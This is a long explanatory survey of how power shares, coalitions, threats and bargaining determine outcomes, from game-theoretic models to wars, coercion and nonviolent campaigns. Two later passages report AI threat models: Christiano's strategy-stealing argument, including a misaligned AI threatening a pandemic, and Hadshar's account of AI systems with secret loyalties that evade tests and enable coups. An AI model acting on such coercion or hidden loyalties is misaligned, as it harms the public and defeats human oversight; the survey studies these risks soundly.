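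Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, and the two larger ones threaten to divide the smallest between them. The smallest can give 10 units to the largest, bringing it to 50. The largest then can't grow further alone, because the other two together also have 50. The state with 35 won't help, because it would probably be the next victim once the largest passed 50. The smallest state therefore keeps 15 units, when it might have lost all 25. So an aggressor with exactly half the resources can be less dangerous than one with 40 units, which can still find allies.

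Whether the state with 35 can take the remaining 15 depends on what the largest state does. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes Niou and Ordeshook's model as one in which every conflict involves all the states, on one side or the other. An attacker with 35 would then face the other states' combined 65. In Jordan's game, the largest state gains nothing by defending the smallest and can stand aside, so the attack succeeds.

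Stopping an aggressor at exactly half would also require everyone to measure power precisely. If the smallest state gives away 11 units when 10 were needed, it has created a state that can conquer both of the others. Even counts of soldiers and money only roughly predict who would win, so a real government would take a great risk by relying on such a transfer. The result is more useful for explaining why states might tolerate a very strong neighbour up to a point than for deciding where that point is.

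### When a bare majority isn't enough

A side with 51% of the power may be unable to eliminate a side with 49%, for instance because defenders have walls and attackers don't. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by letting winning require more than a share α of total power, where α can be anything from one half up to, but not including, one. If the strongest actor has power x and its rivals have r in total, it wins alone when x is more than α(x + r). Rearranging this gives

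x > r × α/(1 − α).

When α is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the strongest actor needs only more power than its rivals combined. When α is 0.75, the multiplier is 3, so a general whose rivals have a total power of 12 needs more than 36. When α is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so he needs more than 108.

A higher α protects some, but not all, of the weaker actors from an actor with a narrow majority. In the earlier example of the generals with 3, 4, 5 and 13, if winning takes more than 75% of the power, the strongest can't rule alone, because he has only 52%. But together with the generals who have 3 and 4 he has 80%, and those three can eliminate the general with 5. He can't then eliminate either partner, because he would need the other's help, and that partner would be eliminated next. He ends up with 65% of the revenue.

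Raising the share of power needed to win can even break up a coalition that was safe. When a simple majority is enough, the generals with 3, 4 and 5 hold together because the general with 3 can't trust the general with 4 not to eliminate him once the general with 5 is gone. If winning takes 58% of the power, the general with 4 can't do this, since he has only 57% of their combined 7. The two can then trust each other, and because they have 58.3% of the three generals' power, they eliminate the general with 5.

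### When chance decides fights

All these results assume that everyone knows in advance who would win. Kerber and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to elections, where the losers usually concede and so spare their supporters a civil war they would lose. But generals often disagree about who would win, and sometimes the weaker side wins.

Polborn and Polborn keep much of the structure of Acemoglu and colleagues' model but let chance decide the fights. If attackers with a combined power of a fight defenders with a combined power of d, the attackers win with probability

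a^k / (a^k + d^k).

The number k measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If k is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. If k is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The paper concentrates on values above 1, which it treats as more realistic. At these values, two people facing the same attacker do better by defending together.

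One half is still a threshold, but in a weaker form. Suppose the strongest of three actors has 13 and the others have 7 and 5. In peace, each receives a share equal to its share of the power, so the strongest gets 52%. If k is 2 and it attacks the other two, it has a 54% chance of winning everything, so attacking is slightly better on average. If the strongest has only 10, peace gives it 45% and attacking both gives it a 41% chance of winning everything, so peace is better. Polborn and Polborn prove that, for any k above 1, attacking both rivals is better for the strongest than peace if it has more than half the power, and worse if it has less.

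But having more than half the power no longer guarantees that the strongest actor wins. With 13 against its rivals' 12, it still has a 46% chance of losing everything. Its chance of winning rises to 80% with twice its rivals' power and to 99% with about ten times their power. A larger k gives the stronger side a higher chance of winning with the same advantage. With k at 10, 13 against 12 already gives a 69% chance. How safe it is to attack therefore depends on the size of the majority and on how reliably strength decides that kind of fight.

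Chance also makes peace less secure when nobody has a majority. Suppose three actors have 29%, 31% and 40% of the power. If the stronger side always won, the weakest actor would refuse to join the second against the strongest, because it would lose to its partner afterwards. If k is 2, the pair has a 69% chance of winning the first fight, and the weakest actor then has a 47% chance of beating its partner. Its chance of winning both fights is 32%, which is better than the 29% share it keeps in peace. The two therefore become allies, even though both expect to fight each other later.

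Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and then turned on his remaining allies. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model this sequence couldn't happen, because anyone due to be eliminated in the second round would refuse to help in the first.

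The middle actor can also force the weakest to fight. If the middle actor attacks the strongest, the weakest can no longer choose peace, because it will have to face whoever wins. The weakest may then join the attack, hoping to face the middle actor afterward instead of the strongest. When k is high, this makes almost every distribution of power among three actors unstable. So in this model, a majority endangers the other actors, but actors can also be in danger when no one has a majority.

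### When fighting is costly

The costs of fighting and a dislike of risk both give a dominant actor reason to leave its rivals alone. Polborn and Polborn note that a cautious person might prefer 45% of the prize for certain to a 60% chance of all of it. The table gives the power that the strongest actor needs to be better off attacking, if its rivals have a combined power of 12 and fight together. It assumes that in peace each actor's share of the prize equals its share of the power. In the rows where the outcome depends on chance, k is 2.

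| How fights work | Attacking pays if the strongest has |
|---|---|
| The stronger side always wins, at no cost | More than 12 |
| Winning takes more than 75% of total power, and costs nothing | More than 36 |
| Chance decides, and fighting costs nothing | More than 12 |
| Chance decides, and a fight destroys 10% of the prize | Between about 15.6 and 92.4 |
| Chance decides, and even fights destroy more than one-sided ones | More than about 26.5 |

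In the fourth row, attacking is no longer worthwhile above 92.4 because the strongest already receives more than 88% in peace. Its rivals are safe because they have too little left to justify destroying a tenth of everything. The last row uses Polborn and Polborn's assumption that the share destroyed equals the weaker side's chance of winning. A fight between equals then destroys half of the prize, but a very one-sided fight destroys almost nothing, so the weak have no protection against an overwhelmingly stronger actor. Whether extreme inequality of power leads to peace or conquest thus depends on whether a one-sided fight would still destroy a substantial share of the prize.

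The destruction caused by fighting can deter the two strongest actors from attacking each other but leave the weakest exposed. Polborn and Polborn consider three actors with 10%, 40% and 50% of the power, and set k at 2.2. If fighting destroys nothing, nobody wants to start a fight. If fighting is destructive, the strongest attacks the weakest and the middle actor stands aside. The strongest expects about 52% of the original prize, slightly more than its 50% in peace. The middle actor lets this happen because a later fight between the two survivors would be so destructive that neither would start it.

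### Does a majority always get at least its share?

A different approach is to leave out fighting and work out what a coalition can guarantee itself by choosing its actions well. Suppose several players each choose an action, and the rules then divide a prize among them. The rules are symmetric, meaning that swapping two players' actions also swaps their rewards. A coalition's power here is its number of members. Two theorems describe what a majority can achieve.

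The first theorem is that in some symmetric games a majority can take almost everything. Suppose ten players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and those who choose the most popular number share the prize. Six of them secretly agree on a random number. Their number will be the most popular, and each of the other four has only a 1% chance of guessing it, so the six get more than 99% of the prize on average. Their average share approaches 100% as the range of numbers grows. A minority therefore has no strategy that guarantees it a substantial share in every symmetric game.

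The second theorem gives the majority a guarantee that holds in all symmetric games, provided it knows how its opponents choose their actions. Suppose 100 players split into coalitions of 75 and 25. The 75 divide into three groups of 25, and each group copies the method of the opposing 25, making any random choices separately. All four groups are in the same position, so each gets a quarter of the prize on average and the larger coalition gets 75%. The larger coalition doesn't need to coordinate better than its opponents, because each group has only 25 players.

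A coalition with at least (m − 1)/m of the players can guarantee itself (m − 1)/m of the prize, where m is a whole number greater than 1. If its share of the players falls between two of these fractions, it is guaranteed only the lower one. A coalition with 70% of the players is sure of only two-thirds of the prize, and one with 60% is sure of only half.

A five-player game shows that a 60% majority may be unable to do better than the other 40%. Each player chooses red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the other colour share the money equally. Two players form a coalition and choose one colour each. If the other three all choose blue, the single red player collects 4, so the pair gains 3 overall and the three lose 3. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players get 1.5 each, so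 the coalition of three loses only 0.5. Choosing two reds and one blue gives the same result, so the three lose even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

The majority can also break up. Two of its three members can copy the pair by choosing different colours. Both pairs then gain 0.5, and the remaining player loses 1 whichever colour they choose. As with the generals, a coalition that would be better off smaller has trouble keeping all its members. But the majority loses even without betrayal. A single actor who controlled three of the five moves would also lose 0.5, because the rules penalise large groups. An actor can therefore control most of the players, votes or resources and still lack the power to prevail.

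Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano applies a looser version of this copying argument to competition between misaligned AI systems and humans whose own AI systems serve them well. If any good strategy that the misaligned systems find is also available to the humans, then the humans' share of influence over the future should roughly match their starting share of resources, whether that is 99% or half.

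The two theorems support this less than they may seem to, because they concern games with symmetric rules. The copying theorem also requires the majority to know its opponents' method, and a large coalition may find it hard to spy on a small one. Copying is also harder when the best action depends on where an actor is or what it owns, since a plan for using a particular mine is of little use to an actor that doesn't own it.

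The most serious objection is that some strategies work for only one side. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a pandemic or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and humans couldn't threaten it in the same way because it doesn't breathe. Humans may also disagree about what they want, obey laws that the AI ignores, or slow down their own AI systems to keep them safe. Christiano discusses many such problems and thinks people would have to work to make the assumption approximately true. Without that work, humans could hold well over half of the resources and still lose much of their influence.

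## Does the stronger side get its way in practice?

Strong states usually win wars against much weaker ones, but less often than most of the models suggest. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was far stronger, and found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of them.

He measured a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's score, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted the war as unequal if the halved score was still at least five times the other side's. Multiplying exaggerates the gap. A state with about 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy scores about ten times as high, or five times after halving, so the war counts as unequal.

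The table gives his results by period. It comes from the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a summary of his later book on the subject.

| Period | Unequal wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

These victories are less encouraging for weak states than they look. A government that expects a crushing defeat may give in before a war starts, so the weak states that do fight probably have more reason for hope than those that don't. Winning also often meant outlasting the stronger side. North Vietnam won because the United States withdrew, and it could never have conquered the United States.

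The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a state's greater power itself weakens its will to fight. The stronger side's survival isn't at stake, so its public or its rival elites eventually force its leaders to give up. The weaker side could lose everything, so it endures more. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this pressure matters but points out that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake. Britain went to war with two small republics in southern Africa in 1899 because it thought its empire depended on the sea route to India. Mack's argument also doesn't explain why weaker sides won more often in later periods, even though the gap in power was similar.

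Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will, as when the weaker side fights as guerrillas or the stronger side attacks civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds.

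Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, people who will feed and inform them, and an enemy that holds back. From 1830 to 1859, Russia fought Muslim tribes in the Caucasus whose fighters attacked its columns and vanished into the beech forests. The Russians eventually felled so many trees that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. The United States could have done far worse in Vietnam, but its defense secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in 1967 that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. Some weak states have therefore survived because their enemies chose to hold back, and that protection is fragile.

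### Why strong states' threats often fail

A strong state can avoid a war if its threats make others give in. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state threatened force to demand a material change from another, such as the surrender of territory. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41%, and stronger states succeeded less often than weaker ones.

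| State making the threat | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |

These threats may have failed for reasons other than the strength of the states that made them. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has a special reason to expect success, while a strong one can risk failure or demand more. A state can also win after its threat fails. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out.

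But a threatening state's strength can also give its target a reason to resist. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a state that gives in may get a reputation for giving in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country must decide whether to hand over territory worth 10, and that it would lose 14 on average by refusing. If giving in has a 20% chance of leading to a second demand of the same size, the country's expected loss from giving in is 12, so it complies. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 16, so it resists. The threatening state could still get its way by paying 3 in compensation, which would reduce the loss to 13. Strong states often don't do this, Sechser argues, because their strength makes it harder for them to judge how much the target cares about its reputation.

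*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a threat works only if the target believes both that it will suffer if it refuses and that it won't suffer if it complies. Greater power makes the threat more credible, but it also makes it harder for the target to believe that complying will spare it. A survey experiment that asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China supports this, although governments in a real crisis may behave differently. The target may also be unable to comply because, as the *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* notes, some demands are so severe that conceding them would put the target in danger.

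### Whether equal power brings peace

Studies disagree on whether wars are rarest between very unequal states, as we might expect if weak states simply gave in to strong ones. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) lists some studies that found more peace between equals and others that found more peace when one side was much stronger. One study found the first pattern in the 19th century and the second in the 20th, and others found no relationship.

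As inequality grows, the weaker state becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but the stronger state demands more. Powell argues that the net effect depends on how much each side already has, a factor the studies generally left out.

In his model, two states bargain over territory. The first would win a war with probability p and already holds a share q of the territory. If p and q are both 0.9, the first state already has about what it could expect to win, so a war isn't worth fighting. If p is 0.9 but q is only 0.5, it may be willing to fight for more. The second state wants to offer just enough territory to prevent a war, but it doesn't know how bad the first state would find one, so it may offer too little.

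Suppose each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of the territory. The probability of war is then

|p − q| − |p − q|²

when the gap between p and q is at most one half, and 25% when it is larger.

| First state's chance of winning | Its current share | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 70% | 50% | 16% |
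| 90% | 50% | 24% |
| 50% | 90% | 24% |

Equal states can therefore be at peace or close to war, and so can unequal ones. Studies that compare only the states' power mix these cases together and could easily reach different conclusions. This could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but Powell couldn't test it because he had no good way to measure how satisfied real states were with what they had.

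Peace in this model can also be bad for the weaker side. When one state has a 90% chance of winning, war is least likely if the other has only 10% of the territory. A long peace between very unequal states may therefore mean that the stronger one already has most of what it wants.

### When unarmed people defeat governments

Governments usually have far more weapons than the crowds that oppose them, but the crowds often win. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counts 565 completed campaigns between 1900 and 2019 to bring down a government or gain independence. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made this comparison famous with their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which covered 323 campaigns up to 2006.

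Their explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and a wider range of people, including some whose cooperation the government needs. Serbian security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. This makes sense if a movement's leverage comes mainly from the work and money it can withhold.

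Critics doubt that nonviolence has such a large advantage. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) argues that Chenoweth and Stephan probably missed some failed nonviolent campaigns, because failed peaceful protests get less attention than failed armed revolts. Their book's most detailed statistical models use 134 campaigns, and in Dworschak's simulations, adding an average of one failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main finding. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that the book misreported some results and that others changed under modest changes to the analysis. They conclude that the data don't clearly support a large nonviolent advantage, but don't show that nonviolence backfires either.

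These criticisms weaken the case for choosing peaceful methods over violent ones, but they don't show that unarmed movements rarely win. Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), which adds overlooked and 19th-century campaigns, still puts the nonviolent success rate at 48%.

Campaigns have succeeded less often in recent years. Chenoweth found that 8% of violent campaigns and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, have failed about 90% of the time since 2010. To explain the decline, Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on the possibility that governments have learned how to divide their opponents. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and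 the campaigns came to rely more on demonstrations than on strikes.

### Too strong to be a good partner

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a little more power. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) isolates it in a laboratory experiment with 240 participants at Wuhan University. In each round, groups of four divided a prize by forming a coalition with a majority of the votes. One player had either 7 or 9 votes, and the other three had 4 each. In both cases, the strong player could win with any one partner, and the three weak players could win together without the strong one.

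In some sessions, players agreed on the coalition and the division of the prize at the same time, and the agreement was binding. In others, they formed a coalition first and divided the prize later, and the division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a coalition of two, a player with 7 votes held 64% of the votes and needed the partner's agreement, while a player with 9 votes held 69% and could take the whole prize.

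| Arrangement | Strong player has 7 votes: joins winning coalition | Average share of prize | Strong player has 9 votes: joins winning coalition | Average share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 86% | 57% | 95% | 64% |
| Division settled later | 93% | 47% | 49% | 32% |
| Division settled later, with messages | 91% | 56% | 40% | 26% |

When agreements weren't binding, two extra votes cut the strong player's average share from 47% to 32%. The weak players often chose each other instead, like the three weaker generals in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

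Letting players send messages about the division didn't help the player with 9 votes. When these strong players proposed a division in a message, they asked for 49% on average but later demanded 70%. Some strong players were still more generous than they had to be. In the sessions without messages, a weak player who was a strong player's only partner got 26% of the prize on average, compared with 33% in a coalition of three weak players. The experiment reassigned players to new groups every round, so a strong player couldn't build a reputation for sharing, as real leaders sometimes can.

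A leader can also find allies while he is weak enough to be trusted, and later become too strong to trust. Ke and colleagues link their results to research on dictators by Milan Svolik and others. In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies can restrain him by threatening to rebel if he takes more than his agreed share of power. But rebellion is dangerous, and the allies can't see everything he does. If he takes a little power and they don't react, a later rebellion is less likely to succeed.

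Suppose, with invented numbers, that the allies' position is worth 50 to them. A rebellion has a 45% chance of winning them 100 and otherwise leaves them with nothing, so it is worth 45 on average. If the dictator took 30 at once, they would have 20 left and would rebel. Instead, he takes 3, leaving them with 47, and uses it to strengthen his guard. This lowers a rebellion's chance of success to 42%, and he then takes another 3. After ten such steps, the allies have 20 and a rebellion would have a 15% chance of success, so they can no longer credibly threaten one.

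Allies would rebel at the first step if they foresaw all ten. But they may wait, because a single step, such as appointing a new police chief, could have an innocent explanation. By the time they see the pattern, it may be too late to rebel.

### A ruler whose soldiers and workers are machines

Weaker parties in these cases often succeeded because the stronger side cared less about the outcome, needed people's work, relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, or feared what outsiders would do. A human ruler whose AI systems could fight, govern and produce goods would be less vulnerable in most of these ways.

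Hadshar (2025) warns in *Extreme power concentration* that a small group with enough AI workers might be able to seize a government without help from anyone else. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him instead of the law. A company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or an attacker could hack many military systems at once. The force might not need to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but those democracies have so far had human armies.

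Even a king stronger than all ten provinces together could lose if enough of his soldiers defected to them. An army of obedient machines would remove that danger, and he wouldn't need the mutual fear Kavka describes to make it obey.

AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders might stop a coup that human soldiers would have joined. Hadshar thinks that audits of AI systems and better security inside AI companies are fairly practical ways to prevent secret loyalties. But people in power might remove such safeguards when they become inconvenient. Whether an AI system refuses an order also depends on who controls its training, whereas a human soldier can refuse even if nobody planned for it.

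People would also lose leverage as workers. Suppose a government collects 100 a year in revenue, all from human work, and a general strike would stop that work for six months. The strike would cost the government 50, so it would do better to grant demands that cost 20. If AI systems produced 90% of the revenue, the same strike would cost only 5, and the government could wait for it to end. Hadshar points out that governments now have a financial reason to keep people healthy and content, because they then work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Elections could still give governments a reason to serve the public, but Hadshar worries that fast-moving events, lobbying and misinformation would weaken them.

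The stronger side's lack of interest would also protect people less reliably. Voters who lose no relatives in a war have less reason to demand its end, and a ruler who doesn't need voters can ignore them. Cheap AI surveillance could also deprive guerrillas of cover in forests and cities, as felling trees did in the Caucasus. A ruler might still leave people alone if they had nothing he wanted, but he would be unlikely to ignore people who were trying to remove him.

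A ruler could introduce these systems gradually, as in Svolik's account. Replacing one regiment or tax office with AI looks like an ordinary way to save money, but it also leaves fewer people who could refuse to cooperate. Hadshar adds that whoever controls AI advisers and news sources could make it harder for the public to see what is happening. People might then never learn that others share their objections.

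Hadshar doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Competition between AI companies could put similar systems in many hands, and AI could make governments more transparent. Citizens with their own capable AI systems might regain some of the leverage they lost as workers, provided the ruler couldn't switch those systems off.

Foreign governments might be the restraint that lasts longest, because a ruler who automates his own country doesn't gain control of anyone else's army. But Chenoweth finds that foreign governments have historically mattered less to the success of nonviolent campaigns than mass participation and defections have, so people would then be relying on a kind of help that has rarely been decisive.

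Even this restraint could fail if one country outgrew the rest of the world. Hadshar notes that no country now has more than a quarter of the world economy. If a country with a quarter grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would have more than half after about five years and 99% after about 25. Hadshar thinks this is possible but would take a very concerted effort. Other countries could use the first five years to catch up or combine against the leader.

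## What can the weaker side gain by bargaining?

A side that would lose any fight can still gain from bargaining if the stronger side would also do better with an agreement than without one. How much the weaker side gains depends largely on how much the stronger side would lose if the talks failed.

The standard way to estimate the result comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who know each other's preferences, are equally good at bargaining and could cooperate in several ways. He argued that they would choose the agreement that maximises

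(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the agreement is worth to each side, and d₁ and d₂, the disagreement point, are what each side gets if they don't agree. Each bracket is therefore one side's gain from agreeing.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units of money, and twice as much money is twice as good for each of them. The product of their gains is then largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left. If the stronger side would get 90 without a deal and the weaker side nothing, 10 units are left and the split is 95 to 5. A split of 94 to 6 would give a product of 4 × 6 = 24, less than 5 × 5 = 25.

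| Stronger side without a deal | Weaker side without a deal | Left to share | Stronger side with a deal | Weaker side with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 99.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.95 | 0.05 |

An agreement is possible in every row, and both sides gain equally from it. But its value to the weaker side approaches zero as the stronger side becomes able to get almost everything alone.

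Nash derived the product from a few assumptions. The two sides don't settle for one agreement if another would be better for both, and they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. Another advantage of using the product is that the units don't affect which agreement is chosen. If we count one side's gains in pennies instead of pounds, every product becomes 100 times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

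The gains may be unequal if the sides can't pay each other. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Without money, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so he gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If each unit is worth a dollar to both of them and Bill has cash, he can instead give up only the book, take the same three things and pay Jack $9, so that each gains $9.

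Fear of ending up with nothing also weakens a bargainer. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and without a deal the stronger side would get 90 and the weaker side nothing. Suppose also that getting four times as much is only twice as good for the weaker side, because it needs the first few units to survive. Nash's solution then gives the weaker side about 3.3 units, instead of the 5 it would get if it valued every unit equally.

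### How threats change the split

In his 1950 paper, Nash considered only cases in which neither side can affect the other without its consent, as when two traders can walk away. He extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In this version, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then bargain as before.

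When the sides are dividing 100 units of money, the stronger side's share is

(100 + its disagreement payoff − the weaker side's disagreement payoff) / 2.

Only the difference between the two sides' disagreement payoffs affects the split, so a threat helps the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Suppose both would get 20 without a deal. The stronger side then threatens to burn the weaker side's warehouse if they don't reach one, which would lower the weaker side's payoff by 20 and its own by 5. The disagreement payoffs become 15 for the stronger side and 0 for the weaker, and the stronger side's share rises from 50 to 57.5, even though it never carries out the threat.

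The weaker side can sometimes do the same. If the stronger side would get 90 without a deal and the weaker side would get 0, the weaker side has nothing left to lose. If it could commit itself to sabotage that would reduce the stronger side's no-deal payoff from 90 to 60, its own share of a deal would rise from 5 to 20.

A threat has this effect only if the other side believes it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), points out that a bargainer can dismiss a threat that the other side would not want to carry out. Once the talks had failed, the stronger side would lose 5 and gain nothing by burning the warehouse. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that credibility is much less of a problem when the two sides deal repeatedly.

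### Patience and the option to leave

Nash's solution predicts the outcome of the talks without describing how they proceed. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled them as alternating offers. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Neither side gets anything until they agree.

Suppose the weaker side is running out of food, so each round of delay makes a share worth 50% less to it but only 10% less to the stronger side. If the stronger side goes first, it offers 9.1 out of 100 and keeps 90.9. The weaker side could refuse and get 18.2 by making its own proposal in the next round, but that is worth only 9.1 to it now, so it accepts. If shares lost 10% of their value each round for both sides, the side that went first would get 52.6, and the advantage of going first would disappear as the rounds became shorter.

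In this model, a side never loses by being more patient, so a dominant party with large reserves can get most of the benefit from a deal without threatening anyone. The effect can be extreme if each round of delay costs a fixed amount. If the two sides are dividing 100 and each round costs the stronger side 1 and the weaker side 2, the stronger side gets all 100 when it makes the first offer. When the weaker side makes the first offer, it gets only 1.

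Bargainers can often leave the talks for good and take an alternative elsewhere. Economists call this alternative an *outside option*. In Rubinstein's model, an outside option changes the outcome only if it is better than what the bargainer would get by staying. A side that expects 50 from the talks gains nothing by threatening to leave for 30, because the other side won't believe the threat.

The table compares this rule with Nash's solution for the case where both sides are equally patient, the rounds are very short and the weaker side has no alternative.

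| What the stronger side can get without a deal | Weaker side's share if this is the disagreement payoff | Weaker side's share if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The second column applies if the stronger side receives the payoff while the talks continue, as when an armed band is already eating a village's grain. The third applies if it has to end the talks to get the payoff, as when an employer could move abroad, but only by closing the local factory. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) show that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution when there is very little pressure to agree, provided the disagreement point is chosen to fit the situation. In wage talks during a strike, for example, the disagreement point should be what each side earns while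 the strike lasts.

The weaker side does better when the stronger side's alternative is an outside option, but the advantage is negligible by the last row. The rule also depends on assumptions about how the players behave. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) studies a seller who can sell to one of two buyers. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the first buyer and 6 to the second. If everyone is very patient, the rule predicts a price of 6, because the second buyer would offer 6, which is more than the 5 the seller would get by bargaining with the first buyer alone. But without further restrictions on the players' behavior, any price from 5 to 10 is possible, and at 10 the first buyer gains nothing.

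### What the cost of war leaves to bargain over

When the alternative to a deal is a war, the disagreement payoffs depend on who would win and what the fighting would cost. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this to work out which peaceful settlements both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose the winner takes everything in dispute, which we count as 1. If the stronger side wins with probability p and the costs of war are c for the stronger side and k for the weaker, then war is worth p − c to the stronger side and 1 − p − k to the weaker. Both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side a share between

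p − c and p + k.

In Fearon's example, two evenly matched sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. Each side can therefore expect $30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose the stronger side would win with probability 0.95, and war would do 0.02 of damage to it and 0.10 to the weaker side. War is worth 0.93 to the stronger side, so the weaker side can get at most 0.07. War is worth −0.05 to the weaker side, so it would rather give up everything than fight. If we use these values as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the weaker side 0.01.

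The table shows how the result depends on the odds and the costs. All the figures are percentages of what is in dispute.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | War costs stronger side | War costs weaker side | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would concede | Weaker side's share under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 95 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
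| 95 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 15 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

War is wasteful because the two sides could have agreed on the same final division and avoided the costs of fighting. Fearon stresses that this is true even of a war the victor considers well worth fighting. But the waste alone doesn't protect the weaker side, because surrender avoids it too. The most the weaker side can get is a share equal to its chance of winning plus the stronger side's cost of fighting. Its own losses, however terrible, don't raise that limit, and they make it willing to accept less.

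The order of moves determines who gets most of what the two sides save by not fighting. In *Causes of War* (2024), a survey by Baliga and Sjöström, a side that faces a single final offer gets only the smallest share it considers at least as good as war. In the second row of the table, the weaker side would get nothing if the stronger side made that offer, but 7% if it made the offer itself. Sending soldiers to occupy disputed land can work as a final offer, because the other side then has to accept the occupation or fight. But if both sides try this and each has an independent 50% chance of becoming unable to back down, there is a 25% chance that neither can back down and they go to war.

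Fearon's result holds only if neither side likes gambling and the sides can divide what they are disputing. The second condition is harder to meet when one side is much stronger, because that side will concede only a small share. If the weaker side needs at least 10% of the land to survive and the stronger side would concede at most 7%, they will fight. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add payments or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

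The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If the weaker side in the second row thinks it has a 30% chance, it will demand at least 20%, and no settlement will satisfy both. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if both sides know the odds, neither will prefer a war to a division in proportion to those odds, here 95 to 5. A mediator could propose that division without knowing what a war would cost either side. But if each side has private information about its military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Even a settlement that both sides prefer may fail if one can't trust the other to keep it.

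### When people refuse bad offers

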